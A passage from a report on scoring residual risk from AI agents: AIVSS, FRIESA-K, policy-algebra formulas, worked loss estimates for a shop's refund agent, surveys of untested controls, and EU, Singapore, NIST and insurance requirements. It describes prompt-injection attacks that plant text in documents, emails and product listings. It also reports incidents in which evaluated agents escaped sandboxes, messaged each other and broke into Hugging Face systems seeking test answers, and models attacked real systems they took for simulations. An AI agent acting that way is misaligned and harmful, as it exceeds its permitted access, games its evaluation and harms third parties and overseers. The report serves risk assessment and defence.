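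In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false material in a public relations agent's document collection. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and a factor sum of 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. OWASP assumes no effective controls in any of its ten examples, so the final score here is 8.9. The other two scores below apply OWASP's remaining mitigation factors to the same flaw.

| Mitigation factor | Condition | Score in the example |
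|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Controls are absent or ineffective | 8.9 (High) |
| 0.83 | Some controls exist, but they are incomplete, hard to enforce reliably or not validated against realistic attacks | 7.4 (High) |
| 0.67 | Controls are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation | 5.9 (Medium) |

These conditions make the AIVSS score depend on verification, since only validated controls get the 0.67 factor. But OWASP is inconsistent about untested controls. Its table gives 0.83 to an approval gate that exists without validation, while its default rule keeps the factor at 1.00 until the assessor demonstrates effective, validated controls. Two careful assessors could therefore score the same flaw at 7.4 and 8.9. OWASP also doesn't specify how many trials count as validation or who should run them, and its report format records the factor but has no dedicated field for the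 evidence behind it.

The mitigation factor is also coarse. It covers all the controls on a flaw together and never lowers the score by more than 33%, so a control that stops 99% of attacks may lower it no more than one that stops 80%. OWASP argues that no control can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, and it calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional. A flaw with strong controls can't score above 6.7, which puts even the worst flaw in the Medium band. An approval gate may also lower the score twice, because it reduces both the agent's autonomy score and the mitigation factor.

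Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to prevent such double counting. In their formula, FRIESA-K, anything that makes an attack likelier or worse belongs above the line, and anything that makes it harder or speeds up recovery belongs below:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, R how easily an attacker can reach the system, E how easily the attacker can exploit it, S the severity of the final outcome and A how far the harm spreads along the way. K is the resistance that the controls provide. It compares the chance of a catastrophe within a chosen period under a baseline policy with the chance under the controls:

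K = chance under the baseline policy / chance with the controls

A K of 2 means that the controls halve the chance. Karim and colleagues calculate the chance with and without controls from a model in which the system moves at given rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. In their example of a bank's agent that processes loan documents, the chance with controls is 22.3% and K is 1.34, so the baseline chance is about 30%. These figures cover a period of only 0.75 seconds, and the simulation starts with a corrupted record already in the system.

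For the shop, the baseline is an agent with neither guard nor gate, against which every campaign succeeds. With both controls, 29% of campaigns succeed (0.64 × 0.46), so K is 3.4. If the frequency is ten, the severity is $2,800 and the other terms are 1, the formula gives the same $8,200 as before. Without credit for the gate, K falls to 1.6.

FRIESA-K has no term for the verification state. If an expert enters a faster detection rate, K rises whether or not anyone has tested the detector. Karim and colleagues add a separate penalty for time spent in a degraded state that is hard to observe, but it accounts for poor monitoring, not missing tests. They also warn that their scores are not amounts of money and are useful only for comparison.

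Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give each control a separate effectiveness against each threat. The risk of an action is a sum over the threats:

risk = Σ (likelihood × weighted impact × residual exposure)

residual exposure = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the estimated effectiveness of each active control against that threat. The shop's guard stops 36% of campaigns and its gate stops 54% of wrong payments, so the residual exposure to fraudulent refunds is 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.29. The gate does nothing against an email that promises a customer money. If the guard also stops 36% of those attacks, the exposure is 0.64. Using a single effectiveness value for the gate against both threats would hide this difference.

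These equations don't include the verification state either. Evidence from incidents and attack tests can update the likelihood of a threat, but the method has no rule for updating the effectiveness of a control. Suppose testers get past the shop's gate in 8 of 20 trials. An operator who raises the threat's likelihood but leaves the gate's effectiveness unchanged has updated the wrong value. If the gate was running during those trials, the likelihood already includes the gate's effect, so multiplying by the exposure counts that effect twice.

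Tripathi and colleagues limit the damage that a bad risk estimate can do. Their software first rejects any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as a missing approval, and uses the risk score only on the actions that remain, so a forbidden payment stays blocked even if its risk is underestimated.

### When the same text misleads two controls

Multiplying 0.64 by 0.46 assumes that the gate works as well on campaigns that passed the guard as on any others. It may not, because the emails that get past a filter are probably the more convincing ones, and the employee at the gate may read the same invented complaint. If the gate misses 80% of what passed the guard, the estimate becomes

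10 × 0.64 × 0.80 × $2,800 ≈ $14,300

The gate then saves the shop about $3,600 a year instead of $9,700. Anthropic's testers also did worse than usual on the dangerous commands its classifier had missed.

Even exact miss rates for each control leave the remaining risk uncertain. Suppose the shop knew that, across the same campaigns, the guard misses exactly 64% and the gate exactly 46%. The share that both miss could be as low as 10%, if each tends to catch what the other misses, or as high as 46%, if the guard misses everything the gate misses. The annual loss could therefore be anywhere from $2,800 to $12,900.

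The $14,300 lies outside that range, so it can be right only if the gate does worse against attackers than the 46% suggests. That is plausible, because the 46% describes wrong payments in general, including honest mistakes, which don't come with a story written to deceive the reviewer.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopping agent uses a digitally signed mandate to prove that the user authorised a purchase. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't cover the product listings and tool results that shaped the purchase. An attacker who plants text in either can get a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't intend. Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS to score 48 threats to the protocol for each of five ways to deploy it, and eight threats reached the High band in at least one.

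Karim and colleagues let operators multiply the benefits of separate controls only as an approximation, and only when the controls act on distinct steps of an attack. They require a joint model for controls that overlap. The exposure formula of Tripathi and colleagues multiplies even when controls overlap, so the shop would have to enter 0.20, the gate's effectiveness against what the guard lets through, instead of 0.54.

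The shop can measure the combined effect directly by running complete test campaigns through the guard, the agent and the gate, with staff who don't know which emails are planted, and counting how many end in a payment. If 51 of 100 do, the shop can estimate that 51% of such attacks would succeed, without assuming that the controls fail independently. These tests take more work than testing each control alone, and they don't show which control to repair, so the shop needs both kinds of test.

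### What to do with an untested control

Suppose a supplier claims that the shop's gate stops 54% of wrong payments, but nobody has tested that claim. The shop can give the claim no credit, apply a fixed discount to it, or report a range.

| Treatment | Effectiveness assumed for the gate | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.54 | $8,200 |
| Discount to 70% | 0.38 | $11,100 |
| Discount to 50% | 0.27 | $13,100 |
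| No credit | 0 | $17,900 |
| Range | 0 to 0.54 | $8,200 to $17,900 |

Giving an untested control no credit is simple and hard to manipulate. It matches OWASP's default and gives the operator a reason to run the test. Jarmak's audits also showed that an installed gate can block nothing, so zero is a realistic value.

But zero credit can lead a shop to remove a good control. If staff time at the gate costs $6,000 a year, the gate looks like a pure expense, and the shop might remove it. If the gate works as claimed, it prevents $9,700 in losses a year, so removing it would leave the shop $3,700 a year worse off. Zero credit also makes a shop with an untested gate look the same as a shop with no gate.

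A fixed discount avoids both problems by giving partial credit for partial evidence. The evidence credits in AgentStripes work this way, and the table takes its 50% and 70% from them, though Naik and colleagues designed them to produce a score, not to estimate losses. An operator with hundreds of agents can apply such a discount quickly and see which agents to examine first.

Nobody measured the 50% used to calculate the $13,100, though the result looks like a measurement. The expected loss is $8,200 if the gate works as claimed and $17,900 if someone switched it off. The $13,100 is a correct average only if these two cases are equally likely. Test results can give a discount a real basis. If a company has tested ten similar gates and found that seven worked as claimed and three did nothing, it has some reason to use 70% for the eleventh.

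A range makes no such assumption. The shop reports that it expects to lose between $8,200 and $17,900, depending on whether the gate works. The $9,700 difference shows how much a test could change the estimate. If staff then catch 12 of 20 planted refunds, the 95% interval for the gate's effectiveness is about 0.35 to 0.70, allowing for the one wrong payment in ten that never reaches the gate. The gate therefore fails to stop between 0.30 and 0.65 of the $17,900, so the expected loss is roughly $5,400 to $11,600. This range is lower and narrower than the first, but still wide because 20 refunds is a small test.

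Karim and colleagues produce ranges by running their model 5,000 times with varying inputs. For the bank's agent, the average score was about 954,000, and one run in 20 exceeded 2.3 million. Such a range is only as reliable as the spread someone chose for the inputs. Ranges also widen quickly when several controls are untested. With both the gate and rollback untested, the shop's range runs from $8,200 to $44,800, and a manager who wants to launch the agent can quote the lower end.

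The best way to treat untested controls depends on the decision. The shop should give them no credit when deciding whether the agent may run, because it will bear the loss if a claim is false. It should compare ranges when deciding what to test next. Doubt about the gate alone adds as much as $9,700 to the estimate, and doubt about rollback alone adds as much as $12,400, so the shop should test rollback first if the two tests cost about the same. An operator can use a discount to sort a long list of agents, provided they label it as a judgement.

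### Ranks, averages and missing measurements

Many risk scores use an ordinal scale, which shows that a severity of 3 is worse than a severity of 2 but not by how much. Multiplying ordinal scores can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger.

Multiplying ratings for severity and likelihood can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the shop rates each from 1 to 3. Losing its customer database gets 3 for severity and 1 for likelihood, a product of 3. A batch of wrong refunds gets 2 for each, a product of 4, so it ranks higher. But if losing the database has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. If the wrong refunds have a 5% chance and would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $50. The expected loss from the database is 20 times as large.

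OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, and tells assessors not to average them and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent. Yet its formula multiplies the score by the mitigation factor, which treats severity as a quantity. A fall from 8.9 to 5.9 moves the flaw to a lower band, but doesn't mean the expected loss fell by a third. The shop's calculation avoids this problem because it multiplies counts, probabilities and dollars.

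Averages cause a different problem, because an attacker doesn't choose a route at random. The gate's average of 54% doesn't apply to an attacker who asks only for store credit, so the shop should calculate the loss for each route and look at the largest loss as well as the total. AgentStripes caps its levels for the same reason.

Losses in a bad year can also be far above the average. If each of the year's ten campaigns has an independent 29% chance of success, five or more will succeed in about one year out of seven, costing the shop at least $14,000. If one trick works every time until someone notices it, the successes will cluster, and all ten campaigns could succeed, costing $28,000.

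The largest weakness of these calculations is the lack of measured inputs. OWASP chose its mitigation factors by consensus and plans to adjust them when organisations report results. Karim and colleagues used values that experts assigned, and they list measurement in real deployments as future work. Tripathi and colleagues report that their software intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, but they count a request for human approval as an intervention. A person could still have approved the action, so the figure doesn't show how much harm the software prevented.

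The shop's least certain input is the number of attack campaigns per year. It assumed ten, but if the true number is 50, the expected loss is $41,200 even if every control works as claimed. The comparison between controls is more reliable, because the number of campaigns changes the expected loss by the same factor for every option. Whether there are five campaigns a year or 50, the shop expects to lose 2.2 times as much if the gate does nothing as if it works as claimed.

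## What surveys and incidents show about untested controls

The shop's uncertainty about its gate amounts to $9,700 a year, and a test would remove much of it. Most companies that buy an agent are similarly uncertain about every control, because developers describe controls far more often than they publish tests of them.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the public could find out about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms companies use to build agents for their own business. The researchers read documentation, websites and papers and tried some demonstrations, but did not test any controls.

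| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| Some guardrail against harmful actions | 21 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

At least 16 of the 21 agents with a documented guardrail had no published safety results. The five sets of results that were published may not cover the guardrails, because only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

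The three agents with documented outside testing were Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Staufer and colleagues found no information about such tests for 23 others, and their totals leave four agents in neither group.

A buyer could easily mistake a compliance certificate for a test of the agent, but an accountant can write a SOC 2 report without ever trying to get a payment past an approval gate. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, has such certificates. HubSpot also names a security firm that tried to break into Breeze, but it published neither the method nor the results, so the buyer can only treat that independent test as a claim. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can act without it, so the buyer has to check which applies.

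A developer that publishes nothing may still have tested its controls, perhaps keeping the results private to avoid helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "none found" from a confirmed "none". They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The safety entries were empty most often for the business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat products, partly because the business platforms leave many guardrails for the customer to set up. Seven of the 13 described such options but no sandboxing. The platform's developer cannot test a guardrail before the customer configures it, so the customer has to test it.

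### What public code contains

Source code shows more about an agent's controls than a product page does. The study of 157 open-source agent projects by Dai and colleagues, cited earlier, also recorded which controls and tests each project contained in May 2026. Of the 152 projects with several routes to similar actions, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, 106 had sandboxing or other isolation, and 101 had rules about which actions were allowed.

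These figures don't show how often a project guards one route and leaves another open. A project counts as having an approval step even if the step covers only one route. Such a gap could therefore exist in any of the 152 projects, but nobody has confirmed how many have it. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, lets a model act through commands, files, a browser, the web and added tools, so an assessor would have to check each route.

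Controls can also have gaps that depend on how someone starts the agent. In 123 projects, an action that the software checks during interactive use might also be reachable in another mode, such as an automatic one. Of these projects, 114 had approval controls somewhere. If the shop's approval gate worked only while an employee had the agent open on a screen, refunds that the agent proposed overnight could skip it.

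Some projects lacked the most relevant control altogether. Of the 148 that let a model run commands on the host computer, 45 (30.4%) had no isolation. Of the 155 in which the agent's tools might expose passwords or keys, 56 (36.1%) had no mechanism to keep them secret.

Tests of hostile input were much rarer than controls. While 137 projects had conventional software tests and 95 had tests related to security or safety, only eight tested for prompt injection or similar attacks. A conventional test might confirm that the refund tool reads "$38" as 38 dollars, but it would not show what happens when an email demands $100. Among the projects in which outside text might lead the agent to take a sensitive action, 97.8% had no test for this risk.

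Dai and colleagues recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails when someone removes the control. The shop's test of 50 emails about $60 refunds would not qualify, because its result would have been the same without the gate.

The study examined public code, as did the trial of AgentStripes on 30 repositories, and operators may have added safeguards or switched them off in the versions they run. Dai and colleagues also developed their categories while reading the projects and did not measure how often two reviewers agreed, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But the gap between the 142 projects with approval controls and the eight with adversarial tests is too large for inconsistent classification to explain.

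### Why developers could not tell

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had all worked on reducing the risks an agent posed to users. Each developer chose one risk and listed the controls meant to prevent it or limit its consequences, along with the difficulties of using them.

Ten developers struggled to assess risks, which also made it hard to judge whether a control had reduced them. Some had no agreed right answer to test against. A developer of an agent for legal and compliance work said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect. Another could not get enough examples from a client's specialised field. Developers doubted that the available general benchmarks resembled the conditions in which their agents worked.

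Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many used a language model to check the agent, and the check could give different results for the same action on different runs, so a single successful run is weak evidence that such a control works. One developer described this kind of check as "introducing another point of failure". Another had a checking agent that could not always tell whether an explanation matched the steps the main agent recommended, because it had too little training on the subject.

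Thirteen developers said mature controls did not yet exist for what they needed. The controls they did have often covered only some cases. For instance, they could not make every action reversible or provide a backup for every tool.

Testing also competes with other work. Twenty-two developers described the engineering work that controls require, which continues after release because someone has to update the controls as attacks change. Fifteen described risks in parts of the product that they did not own or regard as their responsibility. In one case, another team did not prioritize fixing a vulnerability in its tool, so the developers who depended on the tool had to work around it.

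People may give less priority to checking components they trust. Fourteen developers judged how ready they were for a risk partly by their confidence in the model, tools and design, and they tended to rank the risk lower when that confidence was high. One worried less about the agent calling tools wrongly because, in their experience, larger models no longer made things up. Ranking a risk lower is reasonable if the confidence comes from tests, but if it comes from reputation, people may end up checking their most trusted controls least.

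These numbers are counts of people who raised a problem during an interview of about an hour. The 25 who did not mention trouble with assessment may have had it too, so 10 out of 35 is a poor estimate of how common it is. Lee and colleagues also recruited from a single company and chose people with experience of agent risks, who were probably more aware of those risks than most. The interviews are better evidence of why testing is difficult than of how many teams don't test.

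### What researchers have tested

Published research contains many proposals for controls but fewer test results. Truong-Le and colleagues' review of attacks, cited under input guards for its count of tested pairings, includes 452 safeguards of five types.

| Type | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Checking inputs, limiting which tools an agent may use | 247 (54.6%) |
| Detective | Prompt injection detectors, inspecting tool calls | 141 (31.2%) |
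| Containment | Sandboxing, human approval of sensitive actions | 48 (10.6%) |
| Corrective | Cleaning up memory, returning to an earlier software version | 14 (3.1%) |
| Recovery | Revoking access, procedures for responding to incidents | 2 (0.4%) |

The controls that limit or repair damage after a successful attack are therefore the least researched. The two bottom rows contain only 16 safeguards in total, though an operator depends on these controls once an input guard has failed.

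Researchers had not tested 382 of the 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack (57.9%). Of the 278 tested pairings, Truong-Le and colleagues graded 32 as strong, 107 as partial and 139 as limited. A safeguard counts as strong if it addresses the core of the attack and little of the attack still succeeds. In one of the tested cases, an attacker plants text in an agent's document collection, and the agent follows that text when it retrieves it to answer a later question. The study that described this attack tried filtering out unusual text and rewording the question, and both defences received the lowest grade.

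The 57.9% is a share of pairings of a safeguard with an attack, not the share of safeguards that nobody has tested. One safeguard can have a good test against one attack and none against three others. Pairings are also more useful to an operator, since the shop needs to know whether its filter stops planted emails, and a test against some other attack would not show that.

The grades may also make safeguards look worse than they are. Many of the tests come from papers that introduce a new attack, and a researcher has more reason to publish an attack that beats existing defences than one that fails. The counts are rough. Before the two coders reconciled their lists, one had found 412 safeguards and the other 218, with only 172 in common. They agreed on the type of safeguard in 69% of the cases they could compare.

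### OpenAI's isolated test environment

Surveys can count untested controls but can't show what happens when one fails. Two leading AI companies saw such failures in 2026, when agents left test environments that were supposed to contain them.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. That made isolation the main protection. The agents worked in sandboxes and were supposed to get any extra software from an internal service instead of the internet.

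Many of these agents were meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but in practice they could reach both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent first messaged others on 12 May, and the first unintended internet access through the internal service occurred on 26 May. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

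OpenAI had several chances to discover that the isolation had failed, as its summary and OpenAI's longer technical report make clear.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchange messages and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know of the message board or its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
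| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the internal service, and staff found that someone or something had taken control of it | OpenAI shut the service down and blocked the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the breach |

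OpenAI took 55 days from the first unintended internet access to link its agents to the breach. The alert that led to the discovery came 11 days after 8 July, when agents reached the internet again after the repair. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by then, and its records confirmed the link. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

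Monitoring produced alerts, but the evaluation would keep running unless someone stopped it, and on 27 June the staff let it continue. That decision looks poor in hindsight, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Judging the decision fairly, however, would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

In early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, so a repeat of the earlier attack would probably have failed. On 8 July, agents got through using a previously unknown weakness. The isolation also blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet before that agent found another way. A simple connection test would therefore have passed, and recording the isolation as "tested" on that basis would have given OpenAI false confidence. OpenAI now recommends having AI agents attack an environment's defences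 continuously, because new gaps can appear in defences that previously held.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the breach but not the warnings in May, June and early July, or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) bases its account of the missed signals on OpenAI's own report. The independent analysis therefore helps explain how the agents behaved, but it can't establish why the company took so long to notice.

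### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in the partner's environment.

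The company in this case, like OpenAI, expected its agents to be cut off from the internet. Its isolation was only a claim, and a five-minute check, opening an ordinary web page from inside the environment, would have shown that the claim was false. The same check would have missed the weakness in OpenAI's isolation, which was in place and blocked simple attempts. Finding that weakness required a capable and persistent attacker.

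The false statement in the prompt may also have made matters worse. Axios reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A model that believes every target is simulated has no reason to hold back from attacking one. By putting its mistaken belief about the control in the prompt, the operator in effect instructed the agent to treat real targets as simulated. The shop could make the same mistake by telling its agent that a payment account is only for testing, then connecting the agent to the real one.

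The UK AI Security Institute reported a third case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident is evidence about how the model behaves when it has access and should not count as a failure of isolation.

OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Even if both are right, the deployments that failed did not have those safeguards. An evaluation in which agents attack software all day is also one of the riskiest deployments a company can run.

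OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, then reviewed past runs with the improved monitor. If that monitor now detects the July behaviour, that is weak evidence of how well an earlier version would have detected it at the time.

These cases, like the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, became public because something went visibly wrong. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the evaluations in which isolation held or failed unnoticed. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds can look less safe than one that does neither. The incidents do show that skilled, well-funded security teams can be wrong for weeks about whether a control is working.

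### A guard that covered only some of the traffic

A control can also be missing from one route while it works on the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, though it involved chats rather than agents. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers were missing from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

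Most of the exchanges probably had nothing to do with weapons, so their number measures exposure rather than harm. None of this traffic reached the classifier, so neither a better classifier nor a more demanding test of its detection rate would have helped. Only a check of every route to the model, including those closed to the public, would have found the gap.

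## Who requires tested controls

Anthropic chose which routes its classifiers covered, and most organisations that run agents have the same freedom. Laws, official guidance and insurance proposals are starting to limit that freedom. They differ in the evidence they accept, which may be a statement that a control exists, a document that describes it, a test, or a test by an outsider. They also apply to different companies, since the company that develops a model is rarely the one that connects it to a payment service.

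### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

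The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list refunds. An agent that sorts job applications would be high-risk. Suppose a company sells such an agent, and a person has to approve every rejection before the agent sends it.

Article 9 contains the Act's clearest testing requirement. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling it or putting it into service. The company might decide that reviewers must catch at least 90% of planted wrong rejections. Setting that number in advance prevents it from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. The Act sets no number itself and requires only that the threshold suit the system's purpose. The threshold also determines how many trials the test needs. For example, 50 trials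 without a failure are too few to show that the failure rate is at most 1%.

The same article requires the provider to first remove as much risk through design as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify how much an untested control should count in that judgement. That choice moved the shop's estimate from $8,200 to $17,900.

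Testing must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 12 on logging, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the company must test more than how well its agent ranks applicants. Article 15 comes closest to requiring an input guard, because it calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err.

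Articles 12 and 14 mostly describe what a system must make possible. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved every rejection.

According to DLA Piper's summary, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a system's overseers can understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and interrupt it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". An on-screen warning might make reviewers aware of the bias without helping them catch more wrong rejections, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal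 analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many requests a deployer's staff must review in an hour. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this requirement doesn't cover the results of their oversight.

The Act requires tested controls, but none of these articles requires an outside tester. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, with biometric systems as the main exception.

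Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial tests of the model. These tests do not show whether a deployer's approval gate works.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of these rules were due to apply. It delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A supplier that advertises compliance with Article 9 before those dates is making a voluntary claim, and a buyer should ask for the thresholds and the results.

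### Guidance and certificates

Singapore's framework, from IMDA, covers organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from a supplier. It is guidance and not legally binding, but it gives deployers more detail about testing than the AI Act does. The January 2026 version recommends testing agents before deployment, partly to gain confidence that the controls work. It advises testers to check whether the agent sends actions for approval when it should, calls the right tools with the right permissions, and handles errors. It also recommends repeating the tests with small variations, in an environment close to the live one, and testing agents together as well as separately.

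IMDA also recommends testing agents further after deployment and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. An organisation can limit its exposure at first by giving the agent only to trained users or connecting it only to low-risk systems. If a supplier's product lacks the necessary controls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or giving the agent less to do.

Checking whether an agent asks for approval may not show that the approval gate works, because a cooperative model may ask even when the gate is broken. The June 2026 version of the framework seems to address this problem. LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluations, lists the framework's controls in *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. They include attempting forbidden actions "to confirm restrictions work" and attacking the agent to test how effective its guardrails are. The list has 94 entries,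 counting repeats, for 18 risks, but LatticeFlow has not yet linked any of them to a pass-or-fail test. IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI*, and these may fill that gap.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also only advice.

In the United States, NIST had two relevant drafts open in September 2026. Zhao quotes the first, AI 300-1, as covering "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaving whole systems to future work. An approval gate belongs to the system around the model, so a company could follow this draft fully without documenting its gate. The second, AI 200-2, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure a stand-in for what people care about.

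Zhao proposes that anyone who claims a good evaluation result should name exactly what they evaluated, compare the result with a trivial alternative, and let others rerun the test on the same version. The comparison matters because a filter that blocks every email also detects every attack. Zhao also cites a draft internet standard on agents' permissions. It lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the requested action but not the values that determine its effect, so a log that met this minimum could list a refund at the shop without its amount.

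An outside auditor can certify a company's AI management without testing its controls. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers an organisation's AI policy, treatment of risks, performance evaluation and internal audits. An auditor who certifies a company against this standard confirms that it has a system for managing AI, but not that its approval gate works.

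| Requirement | Who it addresses | Evidence | Outside tester | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Not required by the article | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Logging and oversight built into the system | Not required by the articles | Same dates |
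| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial tests of the model | Not required by the article | In application |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Tests before and after deployment, audits of oversight | Not required | Guidance |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Organisations that document models and datasets | Documents | Not required | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that uses or develops AI | Documents and audits of how it manages AI | Yes, for a certificate, but the auditor assesses management | Voluntary |

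### How CER scores a control

An insurer has a financial reason to care whether a control works. Leung and colleagues start from the insurance claim an operator makes after its agent causes a loss. The operator has to show what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, and that a policy covers the result. Their CER framework scores these from 0 to 3 as control boundary (C), evidence (E) and insurance response (R). They score each loss scenario, such as fraudulent refunds, separately because an operator may have good controls against one kind of loss and none against another.

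| Score | Control boundary | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No enforceable boundary; any rule exists only in a prompt or policy | The agent's instructions forbid refunds without a matching order |
| C1 | Some controls, but incomplete, easy to bypass or hard to verify | The gate holds large refunds but not store credit |
| C2 | Controls are deployed, repeatable, monitored and part of the workflow | The gate covers every way to give away money, and staff monitor it |
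| C3 | Controls are continuously monitored against defined criteria, with checks for drift or bypass | The shop also runs automatic checks for new ways around the gate |

A rule in a prompt gets no credit because the agent can still take the forbidden action. Insurers often cover careless employees without demanding technical barriers, but Leung and colleagues argue that an agent acts faster, may hold credentials for far more than its task, can damage a whole live system at once, and lacks the personal accountability that restrains an employee. They conclude that an unenforced rule is weak evidence of control, not that such losses are uninsurable.

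They score the PocketOS deletion C0 because reportedly only the agent's instructions protected the live data. They also count storing the backups alongside that data as a boundary failure, and note that cyber insurance policies commonly require isolated backups. Railway later recovered the data, which reduced the loss but doesn't change the C0, since nothing stopped the deletion.

Approval and model refusal can earn at most partial credit. CER ranks technical controls, enforced by permissions or running software, above operational controls such as human review. Leung and colleagues support this ranking by citing Anthropic's findings on approval fatigue and repeated prompt injection attempts.

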